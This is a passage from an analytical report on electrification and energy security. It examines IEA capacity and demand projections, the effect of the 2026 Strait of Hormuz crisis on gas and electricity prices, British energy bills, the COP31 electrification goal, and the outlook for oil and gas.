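- **China:** electric cars were nearly 55% of sales in 2025. Of the fully battery-powered ones, 70% cost less than the average conventional car.
- **Europe:** the share was 28%, after the European Union tightened its carbon dioxide standards for new cars.
- **Southeast Asia:** sales more than doubled to nearly 20% of the market. In Thailand, electric cars have cost about the same as conventional ones for two years, helped by cheap imports from China.
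- **United States:** the share stayed just under 10%, and sales dropped at the end of the year when tax credits expired.

Cars stay on the road for many years, so the fleet changes much more slowly than sales. Only about 5% of the world's cars were electric in 2025. All electric vehicles used around 250 TWh, less than 1% of the world's electricity. Under current policies, the IEA expects their electricity use to grow about sixfold by 2035, raising total electricity demand by only about 4% worldwide but by more than 10% in Europe. Electric vehicles are therefore a much bigger change for the oil market than for most power systems.

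### Turning 12,000 GW into electricity

How much electricity would the 12,000 GW that Birol expects over the next decade produce? The conversion is:

annual output in TWh = capacity in GW × 8.76 × capacity factor

The result depends almost entirely on the capacity factor. The last column compares each result with world electricity generation in 2025. Van der Leun puts that at 31,779 TWh, citing Ember, an energy think tank.

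| Assumed plants | Capacity factor | Annual output of 12,000 GW | Compared with 2025 generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, as recently built | 12.7% | 13,300 TWh | 42% |
| Solar, typical | 15% | 15,800 TWh | 50% |
| The IEA's renewable mix | About 19% | 19,700 TWh | 62% |
| Busy gas plants | 60% | 63,100 TWh | 198% |

The first row comes from the IEA's figures. The world has been adding around 540 GW of solar a year, and solar output has been rising by about 600 TWh a year, which implies a capacity factor of 12.7%. This estimate is rough because panels installed late in a year contribute little until the next. The capacity factor may rise, because the IEA expects 80% of the growth in energy use to 2035 to occur in regions with strong sunshine, whereas half of the growth in the past decade was in regions with medium or weak sunshine.

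The third row uses the IEA's forecast that the world will add nearly 4,800 GW of renewable capacity from 2026 to 2031, three-quarters of it solar (EconoTimes, *IEA Forecast Puts Global Renewable Capacity Short of 2030 Goal*, 2026). Assuming a capacity factor of 15% for solar and an average of 30% for the rest, mainly wind and hydropower, gives about 19% for the mix.

But 4,800 GW in six years is 800 GW a year, or 8,000 GW in a decade, which leaves 4,000 GW of Birol's 12,000 GW to explain. Nuclear power can supply only a little of that, since just over 70 GW of reactors were under construction in 2025. If the rest were heavily used gas plants, they would generate 21,000 TWh a year, nearly twice the expected growth in demand. More likely, Birol assumed faster solar growth after 2031, or his figure includes backup plants that seldom run, or batteries, which store electricity but do not generate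 any. If the extra 4,000 GW generated almost nothing, the whole 12,000 GW would supply about 13,000 TWh a year. A reasonable range is therefore 13,000 to 20,000 TWh a year, or about 40% to 60% of what the world generated in 2025.

Whether the 12,000 GW is gross or net is unclear from the accounts of the interview. A gross figure counts every plant that opens, while a net figure subtracts the plants that close. If a country opens 3 GW of solar and closes a 1 GW coal plant that ran half the time, gross additions are 3 GW and net additions are 2 GW. Electricity supply still falls slightly, because the solar panels generate 3.9 TWh a year and the coal plant generated 4.4 TWh. If Birol's figure is gross, part of the new output will only replace the output of plants that close.

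### Why 2.4 times the capacity is not 2.4 times the electricity

Electricity demand is forecast to grow by 1,100 TWh a year to 2030, 50% more than over the past decade, which implies past growth of about 730 TWh a year, or 7,300 TWh in all. The world added 5,000 GW of capacity over roughly the same period, so annual demand rose by about 1.5 TWh for each new gigawatt. If the forecast pace continued throughout the next decade, annual demand would rise by 11,000 TWh while the world added 12,000 GW, or about 0.9 TWh per gigawatt. Capacity additions would then be 2.4 times as large as in the past decade, while demand growth would be only 1.5 times as large.

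Solar's growing share of new capacity is one reason. If the average capacity factor of new plants fell from 25% to 19%, for example, 2.4 times the capacity would produce only 1.8 times the electricity. Much of the remaining difference arises because new plants displace output from existing ones. When solar panels supply a city at midday, a nearby gas plant burns less fuel but still counts as capacity. Under the IEA's renewable mix, the new plants could generate almost 9,000 TWh a year more than the growth in demand. Plant closures, lower output from existing coal and gas plants, losses on power lines and wasted solar output would have to account for that excess.

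*Electricity is becoming dominant energy source, says IEA chief* opens with the claim that generation will grow more than twice as much as in the past decade. That would require growth to average more than 1,460 TWh a year, about a third above the IEA's forecast.

### Renewables overtake coal

Renewables had begun to displace coal by 2025, when they generated 33% of the world's electricity and coal generated almost the same share. The IEA expected renewable output to grow by more than 8% in 2026, which would make renewables as a group the largest source of electricity, and to reach 37% of the total by 2027. Solar was due to pass wind in 2026 and become the second-largest renewable source after hydropower. Coal will still be the largest single source in 2030, according to REGlobal, because the renewables total combines several technologies.

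Renewables could take the lead without a fall in coal output. An 8% increase in renewables is roughly 850 TWh. If total generation grew by 3.6%, the world needed about 1,140 TWh more, so other plants had to supply the remaining 290 TWh. Gas was too expensive to supply much of it, and the IEA expected gas-fired output to stay flat while some countries in Asia and Europe switched from gas to coal. It therefore forecast a 1% rise in power station emissions in the year that renewables took the lead. At the 3% growth that Birol later reported, other plants would have to supply only about 100 TWh more, and nuclear growth might cover a good part of that.

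The weather could still change these figures. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, tends to increase cooling demand while reducing hydropower and wind output in places such as Latin America and Southeast Asia. Coal and gas plants then make up the shortfall.

### Grids, storage and wasted output

A shortage of solar panels is unlikely to hold back the expansion. In 2024, factories could have made more than twice as many panels as people installed, and almost three times as many battery cells. Getting the electricity to users is harder. Boshell (2026), citing the 2026 Outlook in *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?*, reports that grids are struggling to keep pace with demand.

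Annual investment in generation has risen by almost 70% since 2015, to 1 trillion dollars, while grid investment has risen less than half as fast, to 400 billion, according to the IEA. Investors put at least 50 cents into grids for every dollar they put into power plants in 2015, compared with 40 cents now. More money alone would not help grids catch up quickly, because permits take a long time and manufacturers cannot supply enough transformers, the devices that raise or lower voltage.

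When a power line is full, the grid operator tells the wind and solar farms that feed it to reduce their output, which is called curtailment. This lowers a plant's capacity factor but not its capacity. If operators curtailed 10% of the output of 12,000 GW of typical solar, about 1,600 TWh a year would go to waste, more than all electric vehicles are likely to use in 2035.

Surplus output can also push wholesale electricity prices below zero. In the first half of 2026, prices were negative for around 20% of hours in California and South Australia, and for 17% in Spain, up from 10% a year earlier. In those hours, generators pay to deliver electricity, often because their plants are slow to shut down or their contracts reward them for running. More flexible supply and demand can make negative prices less frequent, as in Sweden and Finland, where the share of negative hours fell from around 6%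 to 2%.

Battery operators profit from these swings by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive. During the June heatwaves, evening prices in several European markets were 600 dollars per megawatt-hour above the midday low. Shifting 100 megawatt-hours from midday to evening could have earned an operator up to 60,000 dollars in a day, before losses. In Australia, batteries and renewables reduced the need for gas plants at peak times, and wholesale prices in the second quarter were about 45% lower than a year earlier.

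New batteries added more than 75 GW of capacity in 2024, which measures how fast they can deliver energy, not how much they hold. If each could run at full power for four hours, together they would store 0.3 TWh, enough to meet the world's electricity demand for five or six minutes. They can shift solar power from noon to evening, but they cannot store summer solar power for winter. Countries with large seasonal swings will need other backup, such as hydropower reservoirs or plants that run for only a few weeks a year.

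In the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, these obstacles persist and annual solar additions stay at around 540 GW until 2035. That adds up to about 5,400 GW over a decade, less than half of the capacity Birol expects.

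## How fuel price shocks and energy security push countries towards electricity

Birol gave his Guardian interview in the ninth month of a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman that tankers use to leave the Persian Gulf. Expensive fuel gives governments a reason to shift to electricity even if they care little about the climate, and Birol told Friedman that the war had "turbocharged" the shift. But the crisis also pushed some countries towards coal and new gas suppliers.

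### The Hormuz crisis from February to December 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz soon nearly stopped. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the strait, along with a similar share of its liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid for shipping. Qatar alone accounted for around 19% of world LNG exports and has no other route to the open sea.

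On 19 March Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan, the complex where Qatar liquefies its gas. *No easy heat* (Voloshin, 2026) reports that they disabled two production lines that could make 12.8 million tonnes a year. That is about 17% of Qatar's capacity, or roughly 3% of world LNG exports. The paper also reports that repairs will take three to five years, so part of the loss will continue even after ships can pass freely.

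Qatar shipped 18 LNG cargoes in six months, compared with 509 a year earlier. Voloshin gives the period as the first six months of 2026, but it must be the first six months of the war, because Qatar would normally have shipped about 170 cargoes in January and February alone. The IEA put the temporary loss at nearly 20% of global LNG supply. New export plants, mainly in North America, made up for some of it.

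European gas prices rose in two waves. The benchmark, a futures contract traded at the Dutch TTF hub, reached €62 per megawatt-hour (MWh) after the Ras Laffan strike and fell to €44 after a ceasefire in April. According to *Europe rolls the dice on winter gas* (Kennedy, 2026), traders were slow to accept that the disruption would last into winter. They changed their minds in late August, when the Italian utility Edison confirmed that QatarEnergy had extended its force majeure notice to November. (Force majeure releases a supplier from a contract when events beyond its control prevent delivery.) By 1 September gas cost €70 per MWh, a level last seen in January 2023.

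Attacks on ships increased in early October. On 23 October the gas price reached €93.29, and LNG shipments from the Middle East were about 80% lower than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch TTF Gas Contract Rises 6.6% to €93.29 Amid Gulf Disruptions* (2026). Five days later the price passed €100 for the first time since December 2022 and was about three times its level before the war.

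Europe's underground gas storage, which energy companies fill in summer and draw on in winter, was only about 75% full this autumn, compared with 93% at the end of October 2022. By 23 November it had fallen to 69%, and a forecast of cold weather pushed the gas price up 8.6% in a day to €96 (The News International, *European natural gas prices surge 8.6%*, 2026). The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, a think tank, saw limited scope for more pipeline imports, which left Europe dependent on LNG deliveries and the weather (Green, *Europe's winter gas security hinges on LNG and weather, study finds*, 2026). Gas closed at €87.36 on 2 December (每日经济新闻, *荷兰天然气期货涨超4.5%*, 2026).

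Oil rose much less. Brent crude, the international benchmark, peaked at about 115 dollars a barrel (Ship & Bunker, *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist*, 2026) and stood at 93.18 dollars on 3 December. The December price was roughly 30% above the pre-war level, which implies a starting price of a little over 70 dollars. Prices still jumped with each escalation. Brent gained more than 4% on 13 July (Gnana, *Oil jumps amid fears of prolonged disruption in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026) and 4.8% on 1 December, after President Trump said that Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement with Tehran (EconoTimes, *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices*, 2026).

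By then, a lot of oil was moving again. Gulf exports in November were above 80% of their pre-war level, although several tankers struck sea mines at the start of December (Pan, 2026, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*). According to Ship & Bunker, tanker crews willing to take the risk crossed the strait at night with their location systems and mobile phones off, then transferred the oil to other ships waiting in the Gulf of Oman. Pipelines carried some of the rest.

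Gas cannot be rerouted as oil can, because it needs a working liquefaction plant and specialised ships, and no pipeline takes Qatari gas to an LNG terminal outside the Gulf. This is why, in early December, gas cost about 2.6 times its pre-war price while oil cost 1.3 times, and European gas was about 75% more expensive than crude per unit of energy. Countries that burn imported gas in power stations therefore felt the crisis in their electricity supply as well as at the petrol pump.

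### How gas raises the price of electricity

Most power markets use marginal pricing. For each hour, generators offer electricity at a price that usually reflects the cost of producing one more unit. The market operator accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until supply meets demand. The most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all the generators, including those that burn no fuel.

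Suppose a country needs 40 GW in a certain hour. Wind farms and nuclear plants supply 30 GW at low cost, and gas plants supply the other 10 GW at €120 per MWh. All the electricity then sells for €120 per MWh, even though gas plants supply only a quarter of it. If the wind picks up enough to replace the gas plants, the price can fall close to zero.

A gas plant's offer is roughly:

gas price ÷ efficiency + carbon permits + other running costs

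A gas plant that is 50% efficient burns 2 MWh of gas for each MWh of electricity, so if gas becomes €30 per MWh more expensive, the plant's electricity becomes €60 per MWh more expensive. The average electricity price then rises by €54 per MWh in a country where gas sets the price in 90% of hours, but by only €12 where gas sets it in 20% of hours.

The same conversion shows what the crisis did to the fuel cost of such a plant:

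| Date in 2026 | Gas price per MWh | Fuel cost per MWh of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About €33 | €66 |
| After the strike on Ras Laffan | €62 | €124 |
| After the April ceasefire | €44 | €88 |
| 1 September | €70 | €140 |
| 28 October | Just over €100 | €200 |
| 2 December | €87 | €175 |

The fuel cost rose by about €108 from the start of the war to 2 December. That adds €97 to the average electricity price where gas sets the price in 90% of hours, and €22 where gas sets it in 20%. This estimate is simplified because it treats prices in all other hours as fixed. Owners of hydropower reservoirs, for example, can save water for the expensive hours, so they will not sell electricity cheaply at other times.

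The shock affected countries unevenly. In the second quarter, when gas prices were well below their October peak, wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher than a year earlier, according to the IEA. They were largely unchanged in the United States, which produces its own gas and can export only as much as its terminals can handle. In India they rose by less than 10% because LNG plays a small part in its power mix.

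India and Australia both avoided most of the shock by relying less on LNG. Australia, where renewables and batteries helped to bring prices down, supports Birol's claim better than India, which gets most of its electricity from coal, much of it from its own mines. Countries can reduce their reliance on LNG with either renewables or coal.

### Does imported gas explain Britain's prices?

Birol blamed Britain's high electricity prices on imported gas and proposed that the country build its own renewable power. He is right that gas is the main cause of the recent price increase, but whether it is imported matters less than he suggested.

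Hardly any of Britain's gas came through the strait. In 2025 Norway supplied two-fifths of it, British fields about as much, and Qatar about 1%, according to *Strait talk* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026). British prices rose anyway, because Britain trades gas with the rest of Europe and Europe competes with Asia for LNG. On 2 December British gas futures closed at about 216 pence a therm, or £74 per MWh. British gas fields could sell at that price too, so a power station would have saved nothing by buying from them. More drilling would raise tax revenue, but it would lower bills only if it produced enough gas to lower the European price.

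The regulator, Ofgem, sets a cap on household energy prices. In October 2026 it was £1,723 a year for a typical home's gas and electricity together, 47% higher in real terms than in October 2020. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on British energy bills divides it as follows, with the amounts in pounds calculated from its percentages:

| Part of the bill | Share | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale gas and electricity | 44% | £758 |
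| Networks | 24% | £414 |
| Suppliers' operating costs | 17% | £293 |
| Policy costs | 7% | £121 |
| Everything else | 8% | £138 |

The think tank Nesta found that wholesale costs, driven by gas, caused more than 80% of the increase since 2020, or more than £440 of about £550. Anthony at GridteamAI expects the cap to rise by another £443 in January 2027, to nearly £2,170.

Critics blame policy instead. Zobenica (2026) argues in *The UK's Energy Woes Can't Be Blamed on Gas* that the pursuit of net zero emissions has steadily raised the cost of electricity while fossil fuels get all the blame. The Tony Blair Institute's *Cheaper power 2030, net zero 2050*, which supports the net zero target, also says that high costs are "not accidental" and result from decades of policy decisions. Wind farms in remote places need new power lines. The grid operator also pays some plants to stand by and others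 to reduce their output to balance supply and demand.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Nesta is explaining why bills have risen since 2020, while the institute is discussing how high they are. Nesta's figure therefore excludes costs that governments added before 2020. Starting in 2020 also favours the gas explanation, because gas was unusually cheap then. European gas averaged €10–14 per MWh in 2019–2020, compared with €35–40 in 2023–2025.

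There is little doubt that market forces were the main cause of the 2026 increases in bills. Jessop (2026), an economist who criticises British energy policy, wrote in September in *Expensive energy, not Brexit, explains why Britain is stagnating* that they were primarily responsible for the latest increases. Jessop then thought that bills might rise by as much as 10% in January. The actual increase will be about 26%, after gas became much more expensive in October. Network and policy costs changed far too little in those weeks to explain the difference.

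It is less clear whether more renewables would lower bills, because they reduce wholesale costs but increase network costs. In a Carbon Brief interview about Britain's plans for 2030, a supporter of the investment accepted that it would add to fixed costs, but expected lower wholesale prices to "at least match and probably outweigh" them. On the October figures, a 20% fall in wholesale costs would save a household about £152 a year, and network charges would have to rise by 37% to cancel that saving.

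Marginal pricing can also delay the benefit. If wind power grows from 50% to 70% of supply in a given hour but the country still needs one gas plant, gas still sets the electricity price. Fixed-price contracts can help sooner. Britain guarantees many new wind farms a set price, and they pay back the difference when the market price is higher. Britain also buys less gas in the meantime. By July, Carbon Brief estimated that wind and solar power had avoided £1.7 billion of gas imports since the war began.

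Renewable electricity does not lower the cost of running a household's gas boiler, however. Carbon Brief's options for cutting bills therefore include heat pumps, electric vehicles and taking more policy costs off electricity. A heat pump at 300% efficiency is cheaper to run than a boiler at 85% as long as electricity costs less than about 3.5 times as much as gas per unit. Levies on electricity raise its price relative to gas, which discourages people from switching even when gas is expensive.

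### Why equipment is safer than fuel

Birol's security case rests on supply as well as price. Countries have to keep buying fuel for as long as they use it, whereas a solar panel or battery keeps working after its supplier stops selling. Sunlight and wind also don't depend on shipping lanes.

A 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 15% generates about 1.3 TWh a year. A gas plant with 50% efficiency would burn 2.6 TWh of gas, roughly two or three large LNG cargoes, to generate the same amount. That gas would cost about €87 million a year at the pre-war price and about €230 million at the price of 2 December. The solar farm's owner bought the panels before the crisis, so the rise in gas prices adds nothing to what they pay.

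Suppose that all trade stops. The gas plant runs until storage is empty. If solar panels last 25 years and the country has added them at a steady rate, about 4% of them retire each year. After a year without imports, the country has lost about 4% of its solar output and, unless it produces its own gas, all of its gas-fired output. It therefore has much more time to find another supplier of panels, or build a factory to make them, than to find another supplier of gas.

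Solar power is also growing fast enough to generate more extra electricity each year than Qatar's lost gas exports could have. Qatar shipped 491 fewer cargoes than usual in six months, a rate of about 980 TWh of gas a year if each cargo holds roughly 1 TWh. Power stations at 50% efficiency could have turned that into about 490 TWh of electricity a year, while the world's solar output was already rising by about 600 TWh a year. Solar power is far from a perfect substitute, since people burn much of this gas for heat or use it in factories, and they need a lot of it on winter evenings, when solar panels produce nothing.

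Electrification improves energy security only if the electricity comes from a secure source, and countries that depend on LNG, such as Pakistan, did not have one in 2026. If a Pakistani driver replaces a petrol car with an electric one charged with power from imported gas, the country swaps one fuel import for another. It needs less fuel overall because the electric car is more efficient, but it still depends on shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

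### What governments did in 2026

Worland reported that an IEA tracker listed dozens of policy responses to the crisis. Worland expected the new concern with security to favour renewables, which countries can produce locally, and efficiency, which reduces the fuel they need. The number of policies doesn't measure how much fuel they save, though, and many of the year's decisions didn't favour renewables or efficiency.

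Bangladesh and Pakistan brought in fuel conservation measures, and the European Commission called for voluntary savings. The EU also drew up a strategy of 44 actions to limit fossil fuel price shocks, according to a Carbon Brief headline. EU gas demand is now about 20% below its level before the 2022 crisis. Voloshin attributes part of the drop to renewables and part to factories that cut output or closed because energy became too expensive. Renewables and lower factory output both reduce imports, but few governments would choose factory closures as a way to improve energy security.

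Britain temporarily removed value added tax from electricity, though the price cap still rose by 4% in October. The tax cut makes bills easier to pay and, unlike a gas subsidy, makes heat pumps and electric cars more attractive.

Some power companies switched from gas to coal despite Europe's carbon price, because gas was so expensive. On 2 December, permits cost €84 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At typical emission rates, that added about €34 to each MWh of electricity from a gas plant and about €72 to each MWh from a coal plant with 40% efficiency. The coal plant's carbon cost was therefore €38 higher, but the gas plant's fuel cost €175 per MWh of electricity. The gas plant would have been cheaper only if coal had cost more than about €55 per MWh of its energy content, several times its usual price.

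The loss of Qatari supply made it harder for Europe to end its dependence on Russian gas, which it had been trying to do since 2022. Asia's share of American LNG exports rose from 16% in the summer of 2025 to 29% a year later, so European buyers had to compete for cargoes. The EU bought record volumes from Russia's Yamal LNG project. These purchases are due to end in 2027, when a ban on imports under long-term contracts takes effect. The United States suggested that a peace deal for Ukraine could bring Russian gas back to Europe.

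China, the largest importer of crude, cut its imports and refinery output after the strait closed, according to Pan. Its imports are likely to recover in 2027, so the drop is poor evidence of a lasting change in oil demand.

The responses differ partly because they work at different speeds. A power company with an idle coal plant can start it within days or weeks, and a trader can redirect a tanker at sea. Rolling out heat pumps, grids and wind farms takes years. A country can therefore turn to coal in the first year of a crisis and still move to electricity over ten years, provided that its government keeps building after prices fall. New gas contracts are a greater obstacle if they commit buyers for decades.

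### The risks of relying on electricity

The IEA itself has described the supply risks of electrification. In 2025 it warned that risks had spread across fuels, technologies and supply chains, Down To Earth reported. In a foreword that year, the IEA wrote that the danger of relying on a few suppliers of critical minerals, such as the lithium, cobalt and rare earths used in batteries and motors, had become "a hard reality". China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 critical minerals that the 2025 Outlook examined, with an average share of around 70%, and it also makes most of the world's solar panels and battery cells. By this measure, supply is more concentrated than it ever was for LNG.

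Birol's distinction between fuel and equipment is a good reply to this, since an export ban would stop a country from adding electric cars but would not stop people from driving the ones they own. Still, a country halfway through electrification needs a steady supply of new equipment, and a ban would force it to burn fuel for longer. Existing solar installations also need replacement inverters, which convert a panel's current into the form the grid uses and tend to fail sooner than the panels. Some manufacturers can also reach their equipment over the internet, so a hostile government might be able to make them switch it off, which would leave installed equipment no safer than fuel deliveries.

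Blackouts give no warning, whereas Europe could watch its gas storage fall for months. A power grid has to balance supply and demand every second. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Investigators traced the collapse to a rise in voltage that power plants and grid operators failed to control, which led one generator after another to disconnect. A household that cooks, heats and drives with electricity loses more in a blackout than one that also uses gas and petrol.

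A blackout also disrupts gas heating and petrol supplies, since most gas boilers and petrol stations need electricity for their pumps and controls. A home with solar panels and a suitable battery can keep some appliances running while the grid is down. But a long winter blackout would still do more harm in a fully electric city, so such a city needs a more reliable grid than one that also uses gas and petrol.

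Grids are also targets in war. Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations since 2022, and large transformers take a long time to replace. Fuel systems are no safer. The strike on Ras Laffan removed around 3% of the world's LNG exports for years. Thousands of solar farms are harder to destroy than one gas terminal, but many of them may send their power through the same few substations.

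Better grids would reduce several of these risks. The IEA said that annual grid investment had to rise by 50% by 2030, and that networks would need "a strong focus on security and resilience". Spending would rise from about $400 billion a year to about $600 billion. Consumers pay for grids through their bills, so the argument in Britain about network charges is likely to spread to other countries.

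### The 35% goal at COP31

The COP31 proposal called for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy by 2035. The summit's president called electrification the "surest way to protect citizens", according to the headline of a Carbon Brief interview. The IEA's 2026 Outlook, published during the summit, supported the goal. According to Das, it found that faster electrification could lower household energy bills and create 15.6 million jobs, but that current policies would fall short.

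About 80 countries backed the goal. Carbon Brief's account of the summit says they "signed up" to it, while Friedman describes their support as informal and notes that the IEA could not provide a list of them. More than half of the 185 countries at the talks had not given even informal support.

The presidency put the goal into the "Antalya pact", a broad political text that needed consensus. Das reported that a late draft kept the 35% goal and backed carbon capture on a very large scale, but did not explicitly commit to moving away from fossil fuels. The European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours, and the summit ended on 22 November, two days late.

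Accounts of who was responsible differ. According to Friedman, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters would not let the text refer to moving away from fossil fuels, and Europe and small island states refused a deal without it. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, said the exporters had rejected every compromise the EU proposed. Haitham Al Ghais, who heads OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, replied that the exporters had negotiated in good faith and had not paralysed the talks.

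Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the collapse on the EU, which they say threatened to walk out. Writing for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, they report that many of those countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weakness on climate finance. The two accounts agree on the main point, that one side insisted on wording about fossil fuels and the other would not accept it. Which side people blame depends mostly on whether they think the pact was worth having without that wording.

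The electrification goal therefore failed along with a text that countries rejected for other reasons. The goal's design may also have contributed. A country can raise electricity's share of final energy by building coal plants, so oil and coal producers could accept the goal more easily than a promise to use less fuel. But for the same reason, the goal could not replace the language on fossil fuels that Europe and the island states wanted.

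Birol told Friedman that he was "disappointed" and that a formal decision would have given "additional impetus", but he expected little effect on energy markets. He declined to assign blame and said only that multilateralism was going through a very challenging time.

Electricity's share of final energy use is clearly rising, but the slow pace is a problem for Birol's argument. For the share to rise from 23% in 2025 to 35% in 2035, electricity use would have to grow about 4.3 percentage points a year faster than final energy use. Even reaching the 32.2% that Birol expects if countries keep their commitments would require it to grow about 3.4 points faster. In 2025 it grew less than 2 points faster, and at that pace the share would reach only about 27% in 2035.

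## Oil, gas and coal in the IEA's 2026 scenarios

Coal, oil and gas use all reached record highs in 2025, so the fossil era had not ended by then, even if its end only means that use of these fuels has begun to fall. Oil use fell in 2026, mostly because supplies ran short and prices rose. In the IEA's scenarios, coal use starts to fall before 2030 even if governments drop the policies they are still preparing. But in the scenario where governments carry out their firm plans, the world uses about as much oil in 2035 as in 2025, and more gas.

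### The main scenarios

The IEA calls the Hormuz crisis the largest energy shock in history, yet Evans found that the main scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2026 changed little from the year before. The IEA builds CPS and STEPS from government policies, so a shortage changes them only if governments respond with laws or firm plans. A conservation drive that ends with the crisis has no effect on demand in 2035.

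The 2025 edition had brought larger changes. Evans reported that year that the IEA had raised its near-term figure for coal use by around 6%, made the decline of oil after its peak shallower and let gas level off at a higher volume. New Energy World, the Energy Institute's magazine, reported that the IEA had also cut the renewable capacity it expected in the United States in 2035 by 30% after changes in American policy. The IEA left the scenarios mostly unchanged in 2026, so its outlook was still better for fossil fuels than the one it published in 2024.

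The table gives oil in million barrels a day and describes gas and coal relative to 2025.

| Fuel and scenario | 2025 | 2035 | 2050 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, CPS | About 101 | 105 | 113 | None by 2050 |
| Oil, STEPS | About 101 | Just over 101 | Lower than in 2035 | About 102, around 2030 |
| Oil, NZE | About 101 | Much lower | Lower still | Falls from the start |
| Gas, CPS | A little over 4,000 billion cubic metres | Higher | Higher still | None by 2050 |
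| Gas, STEPS | Same | Nearly 10% higher | Close to the 2035 level | Levels off after 2035 |
| Gas, NZE | Same | Much lower | Lower still | Falls from the start |
| Coal, CPS | Record high | Below its peak | Below its peak | Before 2030 |
| Coal, STEPS | Record high | Below its peak | Below its peak | Before 2030 |
| Coal, NZE | Record high | Much lower | Lower still | Falls from the start |

The STEPS figure for oil in 2035 comes from the 2026 Outlook. The other projections come from the 2025 edition, which is still a fair guide because the scenarios changed little. The new 2035 figure also fits the earlier projection of a peak around 2030 followed by a slow decline.

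CPS and STEPS differ by only about 4 million barrels of oil a day in 2035, or 4% of demand. NZE is much further from both. The IEF, a forum of energy-producing and energy-consuming countries, compared earlier IEA and OPEC scenarios and reported that fossil fuels supply more than two-thirds of primary energy in 2035 in every scenario. That cannot be right for NZE, since the same comparison shows renewables and nuclear supplying around half of primary energy in that scenario, but it is plausible for CPS and STEPS. In those two, the fossil share would fall from about 80% by roughly one percentage point a year.

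The 2026 Outlook contains five scenarios. In *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, Beer (2026) found only incremental reductions in fossil fuel demand in four of them. The exception is presumably the NZE scenario.

### Oil

Birol said transport accounts for 45% of world oil use, according to Fortune (2025). He probably meant road transport, since including aircraft and ships would bring the share to about 60%. Road vehicles are therefore the largest use of oil that electricity can replace.

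In STEPS, more than 840 million electric vehicles displace 10 million barrels of oil a day in 2035, mostly in Asia and Europe, according to the IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?*, a chapter of the 2025 Outlook. The average for one vehicle is:

10 million barrels × 365 days ÷ 840 million vehicles = about 4.3 barrels a year

That is roughly 690 litres, which a petrol car using 7 litres per 100 km would burn in just under 10,000 km. Savings vary widely around this average, because a plug-in hybrid still burns some petrol, while an electric bus or lorry saves far more fuel than an electric car.

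At this rate, the 20 million electric cars bought in 2025 displace about 0.24 million barrels of oil a day. World oil use still grew by about 0.7 million barrels a day that year, and without those cars it would have grown by about 0.94 million. To stop the growth, people would have had to buy nearly 80 million electric cars, about as many cars of all kinds as the world buys in a year.

The effect grows as sales rise. In STEPS, electric cars make up more than half of sales in 2035. In a market of 80 million, that is at least 40 million cars, enough to cut oil demand by almost 0.5 million barrels a day each year. But some will replace older electric cars and save no additional oil.

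Oil use in STEPS is nevertheless about the same in 2035 as in 2025. Electric vehicles used around 250 TWh in 2025. At the efficiencies used earlier for petrol and electric cars, the same driving would have taken about 1.5 million barrels of petrol a day. If electric vehicles displace 10 million barrels a day by 2035, they will save about 8.5 million more than in 2025. Since total oil use hardly changes, other uses must grow by about the same amount.

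Some of that growth comes from petrol and diesel vehicles in countries where more people are buying their first car. On a conference call in November 2025, Birol said much would depend on how transport electrifies, especially outside China and Europe. Electric car sales are rising rapidly in Southeast Asia, which is encouraging, but the American market is weak.

In CPS, aviation, road freight and petrochemicals push oil demand up to 2050, The Irish Times reported. The IEA does not regard CPS as business as usual. According to Argus Media, the scenario assumes that obstacles such as weak infrastructure and a lack of finance slow the spread of new technologies. Its oil demand of 113 million barrels a day therefore depends on poor charging networks as well as on demand for flights and plastics. Even so, oil grows by only about 4% over a decade in CPS, while final energy use grows by about 14%,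 or 1.3% a year, according to Offshore Technology.

Road freight is the easiest of the three growing uses to electrify. A delivery lorry that returns to its depot every night can charge there, and it covers enough distance for savings on energy to make up for its higher purchase price. Long-distance lorries need large batteries, which take up part of the permitted weight, and chargers that can each draw as much power as hundreds of homes. The IEA names petrochemicals and aviation, but not lorries, as uses that keep growing in STEPS up to 2050. This suggests that electric lorries and more efficient engines will limit diesel use if governments carry out their plans.

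Aircraft are much harder to electrify because batteries are so heavy. A kilogram of jet fuel contains about 12 kWh, compared with roughly 0.25 kWh for a kilogram of battery. Electric motors use energy about twice as efficiently as jet engines, but the battery would still weigh more than 20 times as much as the fuel for the same flight. An airliner also gets lighter as it burns fuel, while an electric aircraft has to land with the full weight of its battery. Batteries may suit short flights in small planes, but long-haul airlines would need a different liquid fuel to stop using oil.

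Electricity can provide heat for petrochemical plants but cannot replace the oil they use as a raw material. The plants turn oil products into plastics, synthetic fibres and solvents, which contain carbon and hydrogen from the oil. Recycling or plant-based materials could reduce the amount of oil they need. Using oil this way affects the climate less than burning the same amount in an engine, because much of the carbon stays in the plastic unless someone burns it. Petrochemicals would still require oil wells, tankers and refineries even if every car were electric.

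### Gas

Gas demand grows by nearly 1% a year to 2035 in STEPS and then levels off. That is about 40 billion cubic metres (bcm) of extra gas a year, the same as the increase in 2025. The *Stepping up the pace of change?* chapter attributes the growth to abundant supply and to new liquefaction plants in the United States and Qatar.

Companies planned to open about 300 bcm a year of new LNG export capacity by 2030, an increase of 50%. Around half of the new capacity would be in the United States and another 20% in Qatar. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group that favours fossil fuels, cites these figures from the IEA. They imply that total export capacity would grow from about 600 to 900 bcm a year.

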